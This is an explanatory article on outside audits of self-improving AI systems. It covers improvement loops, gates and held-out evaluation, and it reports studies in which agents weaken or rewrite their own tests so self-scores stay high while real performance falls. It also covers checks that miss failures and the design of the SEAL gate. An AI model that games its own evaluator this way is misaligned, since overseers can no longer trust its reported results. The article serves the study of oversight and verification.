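# Outside audits of self-improving AI: keeping the verifier separate from the optimiser

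## The improvement loop and the test that controls it

A self-improving AI system helps produce its own next version. It proposes changes to its instructions, tools, program code or underlying model, tests the changed version, and keeps the changes that pass. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme form in 1965, in which a machine designs a better machine, which is then better at designing the next. For decades the idea remained theoretical. The best-known theoretical design is the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite useful. Parts of the idea are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on text they generated, and edit the software that surrounds them.

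*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on self-improving AI systems from 2024 to 2026, a sample that leans towards recent work. It finds the same bottleneck in every branch of the research, which is the procedure for judging whether a change is an improvement. The paper's definition of self-improvement depends on this procedure, since "better" has no meaning without some evaluator. If the system writes or can influence that evaluator, its scores can stay high while its real performance falls. An *outside audit* is meant to catch this, using an evaluation set by someone other than the system, on tasks that the system can neither see nor change.

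### The loop in five steps

A coding agent, for example, is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to fix software bugs. One round of its self-improvement goes like this.

1. The *optimiser* proposes a change. The optimiser is the system, or the part of it, that writes proposals and gains when they go through. Its proposal yields a *candidate*, say a version of the agent that retries a failed command three times instead of once.
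2. The *verifier* tests the candidate. A verifier is any procedure that judges whether a proposed change is an improvement: a suite of test programs, a public benchmark, a second language model, a committee. Within it a *grader* (a program, a model or a person) scores each attempt at a task.
3. The loop compares the candidate with the *incumbent*, the accepted version that the candidate would replace.
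4. The *gate*, a rule, turns the comparison into acceptance or rejection. The simplest gate accepts whatever scores higher. Others demand a minimum margin, or put up with a small loss.
5. The next round begins, from the candidate if the gate accepted it and from the old incumbent if not.

The improvement loop has many variations. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed up to eight candidates a round for 200 rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of diverse versions so that several lines of development can continue side by side (*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, 2026).

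A gate can err by rejecting a real improvement, which slows progress, or by accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, which is called a *false promotion*. Sun and colleagues call a promotion false whenever the true gain does not exceed a threshold. In their main theorem that threshold is zero, so even a change that has no effect counts as a false promotion. The harmful false promotions are *regressions*, changes that make the system worse. If a regression is discovered later, the remedy is a *rollback* to an earlier accepted version.

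### What the system can change

Sun and colleagues name these editable parts: the prompt (the model's standing instructions), the code, the tools, the training procedure and the model's parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The *harness* is everything around the model, including the prompt, tool definitions, stored memory and the code that determines when to stop.

Harness edits can be cheap. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an undated blog post, reports that an agent spent 17 hours and about $50 of compute editing the harness of the language model Kimi K3. The model's score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, reportedly rose from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks. The gain came from better retries, detection of endless loops and better handling of running programs.

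The same post describes a loop that changes the code used to train a model. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code, trains for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the validation loss drops, meaning the model has become better at predicting text from outside its training data. On nanochat, a small language-model project, about 700 experiments yielded about 20 changes that transferred. The time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Because only about 3% of the experiments yielded such changes, the loop's success depended on how well its test identified them.

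Both loops used a measure of success that the agent did not write, which is a design choice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, sort changes into four kinds: a correction that affects only the current task; a persistent change to weights, prompts, memory, tools or code, which later tasks inherit; a structural change to the *improver*, the procedure that proposes changes; and a criterion change, which alters the evaluator or the definition of success.

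There is a practical reason to let an agent change its own test criteria, even though this seems to invite cheating. An agent that works by trial and error, without a complete specification, needs a growing stock of tests so that new edits do not break old abilities. The agent maintains these tests itself because, as *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out, no human can rewrite the full specification after every edit.

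When the tests change, a rising score may come from a better system, a more lenient evaluator or easier conditions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes two comparisons that help to distinguish these causes. The first scores the same saved version with the old and new evaluators, under identical conditions, to detect drift in the evaluator. The second detects change in the system by scoring successive versions against one fixed reference, which a system that is free to edit all of its own tests does not provide.

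### Three scores that are easy to confuse

A *development score* is any score that guides the search for changes, whoever wrote the test. A *self-score* comes from tests that the system itself wrote or maintains, and it is also a development score if it guides the search. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the possible signals by strength, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. But even a well-made public benchmark yields only a development score once its results are used to propose changes. This probably applies to the 79 tasks of Kimi K3, because in the method the blog post outlines, the agent inspects its failures, changes one part and tests again.

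*Deployment performance* is how well a version does under the conditions in which people will use it. No test measures it directly, because testing happens before that use and covers fewer cases. An outside audit estimates it from a sample of *held-out tasks*, which were not used to train the system or to propose changes.

Sun and colleagues kept the verifier separate from the optimiser in an experiment where a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies land by forest cover. They split the data into separate parts.

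| Part of the data | Number of examples | What it does | Which score it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50,000 | fits each candidate | none |
| Development | 20,000 | gives feedback to the proposer | development score |
| Evaluation | 2,000 or 10,000, from a pool of 60,000 | decides on acceptance | outside audit |
| Held-out | 50,000 | measures the true gain, with no influence on the run | stand-in for deployment performance |

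The evaluation examples count as an audit only because the proposer received so little information from them. Under the method that Sun and colleagues recommend, it received the decision but no scores. If it had received the scores, the result on the same examples would have been a development score, not an audit.

The last row is not deployment itself either. All the parts come from a random split of one data set, so the test conditions match the conditions of use by construction, which nothing guarantees outside an experiment. Guo and colleagues deliberately make them differ by running their final evaluation under altered conditions that the agent cannot observe. A separate hidden audit, not the final evaluation, determines which candidates pass. If the final evaluation also controlled acceptance, the search could adapt to it, and the experimenters would have no clean measurement left.

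### Why an accepted error costs more inside a loop

If a laboratory makes a mistake in a one-time evaluation of a finished model, the result misleads readers but the model doesn't change. In an improvement loop, the result also determines which version the next round builds on. Suppose that in round 3 the coding agent proposes a change to its own code that makes it give up after the first failed command, and that no test task includes a command that fails at first. The new version finishes sooner, scores slightly higher and becomes the incumbent, so every proposal in round 4 builds on the faulty code. A candidate that repairs half the damage then beats the incumbent and counts as an improvement, even though the version from round 2 was better than either.

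If the agent writes both the new code and its tests, both may rest on the same mistaken assumption. Guo and colleagues saw this in experiments with Atari games, where some agents found useful ways to play and later removed them, while the scores they gave themselves stayed high.

An error rate that is acceptable in a single evaluation can be far too high for a loop, because each round gives the gate another chance to accept a bad candidate. Suppose a gate accepts 5% of bad candidates. If every round offers one bad candidate and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, over 20 rounds and nearly 100% over 200. These figures are only a guide, because real errors are not independent and a later change may happen to undo an earlier fault.

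Faults in the improver may well do the most damage. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* treats self-improvement as recursive when a retained change alters how the next improvement is made. A fault in such a change can weaken later proposals of every kind, including those that might have repaired it. An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's reduces the problem by keeping old versions available, but choosing among them still requires a reliable score.

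### Older forms of the problem

Machine learning faced a milder version of this problem long before any system could edit itself. Around 1960 Bill Highleyman, an engineer at Bell Labs, circulated a set of 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 writers on punch cards. Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs used 40 of the writers to train his recognition method and the other 10 to test it, which may be the first division of data into a training set and a test set. Researchers later added a third set. The *training set* is used to fit the model, the *validation set*, or development set, to compare variants and choose settings, and the *test set* to produce the final figure. The third set is necessary because choosing a variant is a kind of fitting, and the variant that scores best of many on one set of data does so partly by luck.

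The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* advises a strict limit on runs over the test data, ideally a single run. In its example, an existing method gets 68% of 100 test items right and the researcher's own method gets 64%, so the researcher is tempted to change a setting and run the test again. The gap is only four items, and if the researcher tries enough variants, one will close it by chance. A self-improvement loop carries the same risk because it consists mostly of changing something and running again.

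Economists know the wider pattern as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell made the same complaint about school achievement tests in 1976. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, acknowledges that critics also apply the law to machine-learning benchmarks. In schools and benchmark competitions, though, the people being tested usually can't change the test. Guo and colleagues see self-improving agents as new in this respect, because the verifier becomes part of what evolves. The easiest way to pass can then be to make the test easier. An agent can end up doing this without any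 intent to deceive, simply by pushing up its pass rate.

Accounting guards against theft and error with an organisational rule, the *separation of duties*. The clerk who approves a payment does not also enter it in the books or check the books against the bank statement. Theft then takes two people, and someone else is more likely to catch an honest mistake. Computer security applies the same rule when it bars the programmer who writes a change to a live system from approving its release. In a self-improvement loop, the equivalent is for the optimiser to propose changes while a separate party controls the verifier and the gate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* lists restricted access to the evaluator and separate authorisation of updates among its safeguards, and warns that using a different prompt or a different judge does not by itself make an evaluation independent.

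An outside check needs more than a different author. A test written by someone else is still a poor check if the optimiser can read it or infer its contents from the scores returned over fifty rounds. Even a secret test can mislead. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that a held-out benchmark may still lack independence if its grader belongs to the same family as the judge that guided the search, because the two can share systematic errors.

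## Why a system's own tests miss its regressions

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when the optimiser also controls the verifier and nothing else checks its changes. A language model wrote a program that chose the moves in old Atari video games, along with a file of tests for that program. In each of ten rounds, it read the current code and the results of its own tests, then revised both files. The tests returned a self-score between 0 and 1, usually the share of tests that the program passed.

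In the hidden final evaluation, the experimenters averaged each program's score over 30 complete games, six from each of five random starting points. One of the altered conditions was "sticky actions", in which the game sometimes repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one.

### High self-scores and poor play

Seven models each worked on five games, producing 35 final programs. Every program ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but in the hidden evaluation, 15 did worse than a player that presses buttons at random.

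| Game | Random play | Human reference | Final programs, hidden score | Final programs, self-score | Below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0.0 to 19.1 | 0.77 to 1.00 | 1 of 7 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 0.83 to 1.00 | 6 of 7 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 0.0 to 310.0 | 0.86 to 1.00 | 3 of 7 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 to 110.0 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 7 |
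| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 180.0 to 1,572.3 | 0.81 to 1.00 | 2 of 7 |

The count of 15 overstates how bad the Pong results are. In Pong, the lowest possible score is −21 and random play gets −20.7, so six of the 15 programs count as "below random" because they lost every point instead of nearly every point. Most of the other nine scored well below random play. Qwen3.6-Plus ended below random in all five games with self-scores of 0.92 or more, and GPT-5.5 scored 0 in Seaquest while its program passed all its tests.

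A self-score of 1.00 also means only that the program passed the tests the model came up with, not that it plays well, so the two scores are not on the same scale. Part of the shortfall may come from the altered game conditions. Changes in both scores over a single run are better evidence.

### Failure to discover and failure to retain

In Breakout the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air and knock out bricks. One run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a hidden score of 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Its self-score stayed near 1.00 all the way, so it revealed neither drop. The altered conditions can't explain these swings, because they applied throughout. Chance variation between games may partly explain them.

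Guo and colleagues distinguish two failures. In a *failure to discover*, the model never finds a good program, but its tests are so easy that they pass anyway. Pong is mostly this kind of failure. In a *failure to retain*, the model finds something useful but later edits it away, and the tests change with the program, so they still pass.

A gate can prevent a failure to retain by refusing the bad edit, but it can't do much about a failure to discover, since there is no good version to protect. In a smaller Breakout experiment with four models, the unprotected programs ended at 7.7 on average, 6.9 points below their own best versions, a loss of nearly half.

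Guo and colleagues also conclude that weaker models tend to destroy their own good strategies, while stronger ones are more stable and merely misjudge how they will do in deployment. Results from the smaller experiment don't fit this well. GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points from its peak, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 5.8, and MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 2.3, though it had few points to lose.

### How the tests come to miss the fault

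If a model assumes that a ball always bounces in a certain way, it will write a program that produces that bounce and a test that checks for it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that such a test shows the program does what the model expected, which may differ from how the ball really bounces.

*VerifierBench* (2026) shows how this happens in software repair. Agents wrote programs that check whether a proposed bug fix is valid, then tested these checkers. The paper analyses 16 checkers that imposed conditions the task did not justify. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that the unjustified condition already allowed. In one case, a bug in the web framework Django, the agent kept repairing its test set-up until a good sample fix passed and a bad one failed, but it never tried a fix in another kind of file. The paper calls this *confirmatory self-testing*. More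 tests of the same sort would not have helped, and neither would more bad fixes, because a bad fix can fail on the unjustified condition and make the checker look right. These checkers were too strict, but the same blind spot arises with checkers that are too lenient.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had agents write finite element programs, which compute how structures bend, vibrate or break. They examined 249 cases in which an agent submitted a finished program that then failed an independent evaluation. In 73.1% of the cases the agent's tests covered too little, in 70.3% the agent relied on general consistency checks, and in 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the program. Language models sorted the cases using the researchers' codebook, and a case could fall into several categories. Because all 249 cases are failures, the percentages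 don't measure how often self-checking fails overall, but they suggest that inadequate coverage is a more common problem than an error shared by program and test.

Hamdi and colleagues also found that writing programs and writing tests are different skills. The model that was best at programming got 87.1% of its single attempts right, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct reference program and rejected the faulty programs planted among the samples. The best test writer, a different model, reached 82.6%. In an exploratory trial with separate agents for coding and testing, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, against at most 78.8% for any agent working alone.

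*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two gaps that better tests would still leave. The *requirement gap* is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. The *model gap* is the difference between the test environment and the real one. Stricter requirements narrow only the requirement gap, and even a machine-checked proof closes neither, because it covers only the written requirements and the assumed environment. The sticky actions in the Atari experiment are a small, deliberate model gap.

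### Three internal rules

The obvious way to stop a model from weakening its own tests is to forbid it. Guo and colleagues tried this and two other rules that need no outside evidence.

Under the *stricter-tests rule*, the model may edit its tests only to make them harder. This stops the model from deleting an inconvenient test or lowering a pass mark, but it can still make the tests ever harder for situations that rarely come up, while the program gets worse everywhere else.

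The *baseline rule* requires a candidate to beat a trivial program. This blocks empty tests, which any program would pass. But a Breakout program that has dropped from 18 points to 8 still easily beats a trivial player. The rule misses the drop because it doesn't compare the candidate with the incumbent.

The *self-test gate* accepts a candidate program if it passes the model's own tests. If the candidate fails, the loop keeps the last accepted program and its tests, so lenient tests from a rejected candidate don't carry over. A faulty candidate still passes whenever its tests contain the same mistake.

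The table shows the hidden Breakout scores after ten rounds. Each entry is the mean of three runs, and the figure after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Model | No protection | Stricter-tests rule | Baseline rule | Self-test gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 |
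| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | ran out of time |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 |

The stricter-tests rule and the baseline rule each left four of the six models with worse scores than no protection. The average score across the models was 9.1 without protection, 7.3 with stricter tests and 6.1 with the baseline. Three runs per entry, with spreads this wide, are too few to conclude that the two rules do harm, but there is no sign that they help. The five models that finished under the self-test gate averaged 9.6 with it and 9.8 without protection.

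The self-test gate did much better in the smaller experiment, where every condition got the same number of proposals. It averaged 13.9, compared with 7.7 without protection, and the final programs were only 0.5 points below their peaks instead of 6.9. The hidden audit averaged slightly more, at 15.4. So the evidence against internal rules is less uniform than Guo and colleagues suggest, and keeping the last accepted version may account for a good part of the benefit. But GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 under the self-test gate in one experiment and 19.9 in the other, and the gate is not a dependable safeguard while that difference is unexplained.

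### A limit on what internal evidence can decide

Guo and colleagues use an inequality to answer, in general terms, whether a cleverer internal rule could do better. It needs two probability distributions over everything the system can see when the gate decides, such as code, logs and test results. P₊ is the distribution when the candidate is sound, and P₋ is the distribution when it is a regression. Any gate can be described by the set R of observations that lead it to reject the candidate.

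1. The gate wrongly rejects a sound candidate when the evidence happens to fall in R. Call this false-rejection rate α, so α = P₊(R).
2. It wrongly accepts a regression when the evidence falls outside R. Call this false-acceptance rate β, so β = 1 − P₋(R).
3. Adding the two gives α + β = 1 − [P₋(R) − P₊(R)].
4. The *total variation distance* TV between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of observations. The bracket can't exceed it, so α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

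Suppose a system's only evidence is whether its tests passed, and that 95% of sound candidates pass but so do 75% of regressions. The distance is then 0.2, so the rate of rejecting sound candidates (α) and the rate of accepting regressions (β) add up to at least 0.8, and at least one of them must be 0.4 or more. Accepting whatever passes gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.75, while accepting everything gives α = 0 and β = 1. A gate could push β below 0.4, but only by rejecting more than 40% of sound candidates. Even a β of 0.4 is too high over repeated rounds, because with independent errors the chance of stopping five regressions out of five is 0.6⁵, about 8%.

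The inequality covers every rule that uses the same evidence, so a longer deliberation, a vote among several models or a second model reading the same log can't get below the limit. Only new observations that come out differently for sound and faulty candidates can lower it. One test with an unusual bounce of the ball may add much more than another hundred with the usual bounce, which add almost nothing.

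The inequality does not give the distance, though, so someone has to measure or estimate it for each system. Guo and colleagues call the limit conditional, and they don't claim that internal evidence is always uninformative or that their audit is the only remedy.

Internal evidence is enough when the distance is close to 1. At a distance of 0.98, for example, the inequality permits error rates of 1% each. The distance tends to be large when the system can run a tool that doesn't depend on its own expectations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists code analysers, proof checkers and fuzzers (which feed a program unusual inputs and check for crashes). The system may run such a tool itself, provided that it can't alter the tool and that crashes or proofs are what matter.

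An evaluator that changes along with the system can still be useful. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a framework for self-improving agents in which the evaluators evolve together with the agents they score. The criterion stays fixed within each stage of the search and changes only between stages. On two coding benchmarks with known correct results, the agents did better than those of an earlier method. The study also reports gains in writing papers and proofs, but no fixed benchmark can score these texts directly, so it is harder to tell whether the texts improved or the evaluator became more lenient.

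### Constraints written into the prompt

Another approach is to list properties that no change may break. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 problems for up to 20 cycles, with 63 each in programming, school mathematics and factual questions. According to the appendix, the prompt for each new cycle includes a list of the constraints that the last answer violated and an instruction to fix them. The process stops if an answer satisfies none of its constraints. The paper calls this a "constraint preserving loss", although it is not a loss in the usual machine-learning sense of a number that training pushes down.

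The quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, with no violations. For factual questions it rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, with 170 violations, 91 of which were fabrications. A simple program can check whether an answer is valid Python or imports a forbidden library, but it can't recognise an invented fact as easily.

The method can miss regressions because a program can be valid Python, import nothing forbidden and still return the wrong result. Sahoo and colleagues add a drift index, which measures how far an answer has moved from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. But the index doesn't measure whether the answer got better or worse. Changing "less than" to "less than or equal" can ruin a program while barely moving the index, and a proper rewrite of a bad first answer moves it a lot.

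The experiment doesn't show what the safeguards contributed, either, because there was no run without them. Sahoo and colleagues only reason that such a run would probably drift more. They scored quality against reference solutions and fed the results back into the prompts, so the loop had outside information that a system with only its own tests lacks. The figures are also inconsistent. The share of problems that settled on a stable answer is 27.5% in one passage and 91.5% in another. The total of 3,780 cycles is 189 times 20, which would mean that no problem stopped early, though most supposedly settled after eight or nine cycles.

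### Classifiers and a proven safe region

The information limit concerns a single decision, while Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an endless series of them. A gate should keep accepting safe changes indefinitely, but the expected number of unsafe changes it accepts should stay finite. Scrivens considers gates that classify a change by its features, in cases where an unsafe change can have any features that a safe one can. If such a gate accepts a share s of safe changes and a share f of unsafe ones, then s ≤ C·fᵇ, where C is a constant and b lies between 0 and 1.

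So s has to shrink along with f. If f falls quickly enough for its sum to stay finite, for example as 1/n² at the n-th change, then under fairly mild conditions the sum of s is also finite, and the gate eventually rejects nearly every candidate. This is stricter than the information limit, which still allows a gate with f = 0 to accept some safe changes. The theorem doesn't cover some very slow schedules for f, but a version for finite runs does. For one moderate degree of overlap and a limit of one expected false acceptance, with safe and unsafe candidates each counted at every step, even the best classifier accepts only about 9 safe changes in 100 steps and about 87 in a million steps.

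In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) trained 18 classifiers to judge changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Over 500 rounds, one classifier accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones. A version with regular retraining accepted only 2% of the unsafe changes, but only 1% of the safe ones. The rates of false rejection and false acceptance add up to 0.95 for the first classifier and 1.01 for the retrained version, compared with 1 for a coin toss.

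Scrivens reports that all 18 classifiers fail, but any gate with a constant error rate fails over an endless run, even one that errs once in a million. The classifiers also used only the network's parameters to assess a change, not the robot's behaviour. When gates from safe reinforcement learning could use the full simulation, two out of three had no false acceptances. This fits the information limit, because the simulation provides evidence about behaviour that a gate can't get from the parameters.

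The alternative in both papers is a gate that admits only changes inside a region that is provably safe. It works like this.

1. Take a network that steers the robot safely on a fixed list of 100 routes, and measure how close it ever comes to an obstacle. This margin m was 0.326.
2. Find a number L that limits how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. Here L was 44.57.
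3. Divide to get r = m/L, about 0.0073. A change shorter than r can't shift the path far enough to hit anything.
4. Accept a change if its length is below r and reject it otherwise.

The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe. Scrivens estimated L from samples and added a safety factor. For a range of networks with up to 17,408 parameters, there are also calculated bounds, which prove the guarantee.

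But the 500 changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had to judge. When the changes were the same size, the gate accepted none. To make larger changes, the system has to move to the edge of the region, verify the network again and draw a new region around it. When Scrivens did this with a simulated arm among obstacles, four of five runs had no false acceptances and the fifth had 6 in 400 checks.

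Scrivens tested the gate on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using estimated values of L and counting the model as safe if it passed ten adversarial prompts. The gate accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and the full checks found no violation. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead, 20 of 49 full checks failed, and the model also failed at the end of the run.

The guarantee is therefore only as good as the property behind it and the list of cases. It also covers safety, not improvement, so a change that slows the robot but keeps it clear of the obstacles stays inside the region and passes the gate.

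### Improved programs that do not report their own failures

A program can also get worse without being edited, when its environment changes. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied whether self-improved programs detect such changes. Agents wrote and revised programs in five domains: two arcade games, a survival game, server management for an online service, and a daily report compiled from several apps. In some formats, the agents also had to write runtime checks that would raise an alarm when an assumption behind the program no longer held. After the programs reached high scores, the researchers changed the environment in ways that left the task feasible, and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half its original performance.

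In programs written by the coding agent Codex, the checks missed 52% of the failures in the game Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in server management and 89% in the daily report. They caught every failure only in the survival game, which had just eight. One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver adds one to the number of divers on board. After the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again, so the check had nothing to test and the program raised no alarm, even though it was rescuing nobody.

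Most of the failures in the two arcade games and server management were easy to detect. A simple rule that raises an alarm when successes fall below half their usual number missed only 7% to 9% of them. No such rule was possible in the daily report, because the program couldn't observe whether its report was correct. Once someone called it, Codex fixed 69 of 77 unreported failures in Seaquest, all 37 in server management and all 55 in the daily report, even without a hint about what had changed.

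The evidence was in the records but the checks didn't use it, so the information limit was not the obstacle here. When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the records to the Seaquest checks, the misses fell from 52% to 4%. The improvement loop had chosen which versions to keep by task score alone, so it didn't reward programs for detecting problems.

When Cao and colleagues told the agents that they would be called back only if a check broke, Codex's misses fell from 69% to 6% in new Seaquest programs and from 95% to 0% in the daily report. The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction. Three open models given the same advice still missed 84% to 100% of the failures. When Codex was told to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its Seaquest monitors sounded an alarm in 99.8% of the episodes where nothing had changed.

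The exact percentages are uncertain. Five of the changes account for 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, counting programs with and without checks, and the confidence interval for the share of misses stays above one half only for the daily report. The practical effect of the misses is easier to see in a replay of ten-day Seaquest deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. Over the ten days, the programs achieved 35% of their normal value with no call for repair, 46% when they relied on their own checks to call for it, and 86% when the call came on the day of the change. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer, while still relying on the programs' own checks to call for repair, added one percentage point.

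## How an outside audit decides on each change

To fix the failures in their Atari experiments, Guo and colleagues propose a gate called the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). The agent still writes its own tests and can use them for debugging, but they no longer determine which program it keeps. Instead, software that the agent can't reach runs the old and new programs in hidden games and compares their scores. This audit is ordinary code, with no language model or person acting as judge.

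### One round of SEAL

At the start of a round, the system holds an accepted state made up of the game-playing program and the agent's tests for it. The agent submits a new version of both.

1. **Validity check.** The software runs basic checks on the candidate. If it fails them, the round ends in a rejection and the audit never runs.
2. **Self-test.** The candidate's own tests produce a self-score, which the software records for later analysis.
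3. **Audit of the incumbent.** The old program plays a fixed set of hidden game instances several times each. Its average score is b.
4. **Audit of the candidate.** The new program goes through the same procedure and gets an average score c.
5. **Allowance.** The software calculates how much of a drop it will tolerate, d = max(minimum, r × |b|). The minimum is a fixed number of points and r is a fixed percentage.
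6. **Decision.** If c ≥ b − d, the new program and its tests become the accepted state. Otherwise the system returns to the whole previous state, the old tests included.
7. **Feedback.** The agent learns only whether the gate accepted or rejected its proposal. The game instances, the scores and the allowance stay hidden.

Guo and colleagues write that the self-score loses its "sole authority to deploy", but in their algorithm it has no authority at all, since step 6 uses only b, c and d.

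The allowance stops the gate from rejecting a sound candidate because of a little bad luck. The minimum matters when b is close to zero, because any percentage of it is then tiny. The absolute value matters in Pong, where scores are usually negative and r × b would be negative too.

Suppose the incumbent's audit score, b, is 14.2, a figure from one of the DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs, and r is 5%. I made up the 5% because the main text of the paper gives no value for r or the minimum. With these numbers, r × |b| is 0.71, and if the minimum is smaller than that, the threshold is 14.2 − 0.71 = 13.49. A candidate that scores 13.6 passes, even though it did worse than the incumbent. A candidate that scores 13.4 fails, and the agent starts the next round from the old program and the old tests.

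When a Pong incumbent has the minimum score of −21, no candidate can score lower, so the gate accepts every valid one. This is harmless, and the agent can keep searching.

### Results in Breakout

The table compares SEAL's hidden Breakout scores after ten rounds with those of the internal rules. Each entry again shows the mean and spread of three runs. For each model, the third column gives the best score among the three internal rules, which biases the comparison in their favour.

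| Model | No protection | Best internal rule | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 (self-test gate) | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 (self-test gate) | 30.0 ± 9.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 (self-test gate) | 13.5 ± 8.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 (stricter tests) | 35.1 ± 26.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 (stricter tests) | 20.9 ± 9.6 |
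| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 (two rules tied) | 15.2 ± 7.6 |

SEAL has the highest mean in every row. Across the six models it averages 21.5, compared with 9.1 without protection and 10.2 for the best internal rules, a comparison that favours the internal rules. Gemini-3-Flash comes close to the human reference score of 30.5.

The individual runs are much less consistent. Doubao's best and worst runs under SEAL are 52 points apart, so the worst scored at most 18, below the model's unprotected average. MiniMax gains only 0.7 points over its self-test gate. Gemini-3-Flash is the only model whose figures guarantee that its worst run under SEAL beat its best unprotected run. All six models moved in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one model's result.

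Guo and colleagues replayed one game with each program from the same random start. The program that SEAL had kept scored 32. The programs from the unprotected run and the three internal rules scored between 2 and 6, because their paddles soon stopped moving in time with the ball.

### Results in other games

Guo and colleagues also compared SEAL against no protection in three more games, using four models. These games did not include Seaquest, where every unprotected program had done badly.

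| Model | Ms. Pac-Man | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 204 ± 140 → 1,092 ± 213 | −21 → −21 | 310 ± 31 → 297 ± 22 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1,572 ± 1,652 → 1,713 ± 763 | −16 → −4 | 282 ± 44 → 392 ± 37 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 364 ± 260 → 552 ± 237 | −21 → −21 | 137 ± 135 → 315 ± 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 779 ± 320 → 801 ± 410 | −21 → −6 | 272 ± 49 → 640 ± 28 |

Each cell gives the unprotected score first and SEAL's second. SEAL does better in nine of the 12 comparisons, ties in two and does worse in one. Several of the nine gains are weak. GPT-5.5 gains 22 points in Ms. Pac-Man, but its runs differ by hundreds of points. Another table in the paper also gives its unprotected score as 879 instead of 779, which would turn the gain into a loss. The Pong entries have no spread. The clearest gains are DeepSeek's in Ms. Pac-Man and GPT-5.5's in Space Invaders, both far larger than the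 differences between runs.

The two ties are both at the bottom of the Pong scale, where the agent had found no strategy for a gate to protect.

### What causes the gain

Unlike an unprotected loop, SEAL can return to an earlier state, and it uses outside evidence to decide when to do so. The conditions in the main Breakout experiment also differed in the number of proposals, so some of the gain could come from extra search.

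In the smaller Breakout experiment, where every condition had the same number of proposals, SEAL averaged 15.4, which was 7.7 points more than the unprotected loop. The self-test gate, which has no outside evidence, beat the unprotected loop by 6.2 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored slightly higher than SEAL (16.4 against 16.2).

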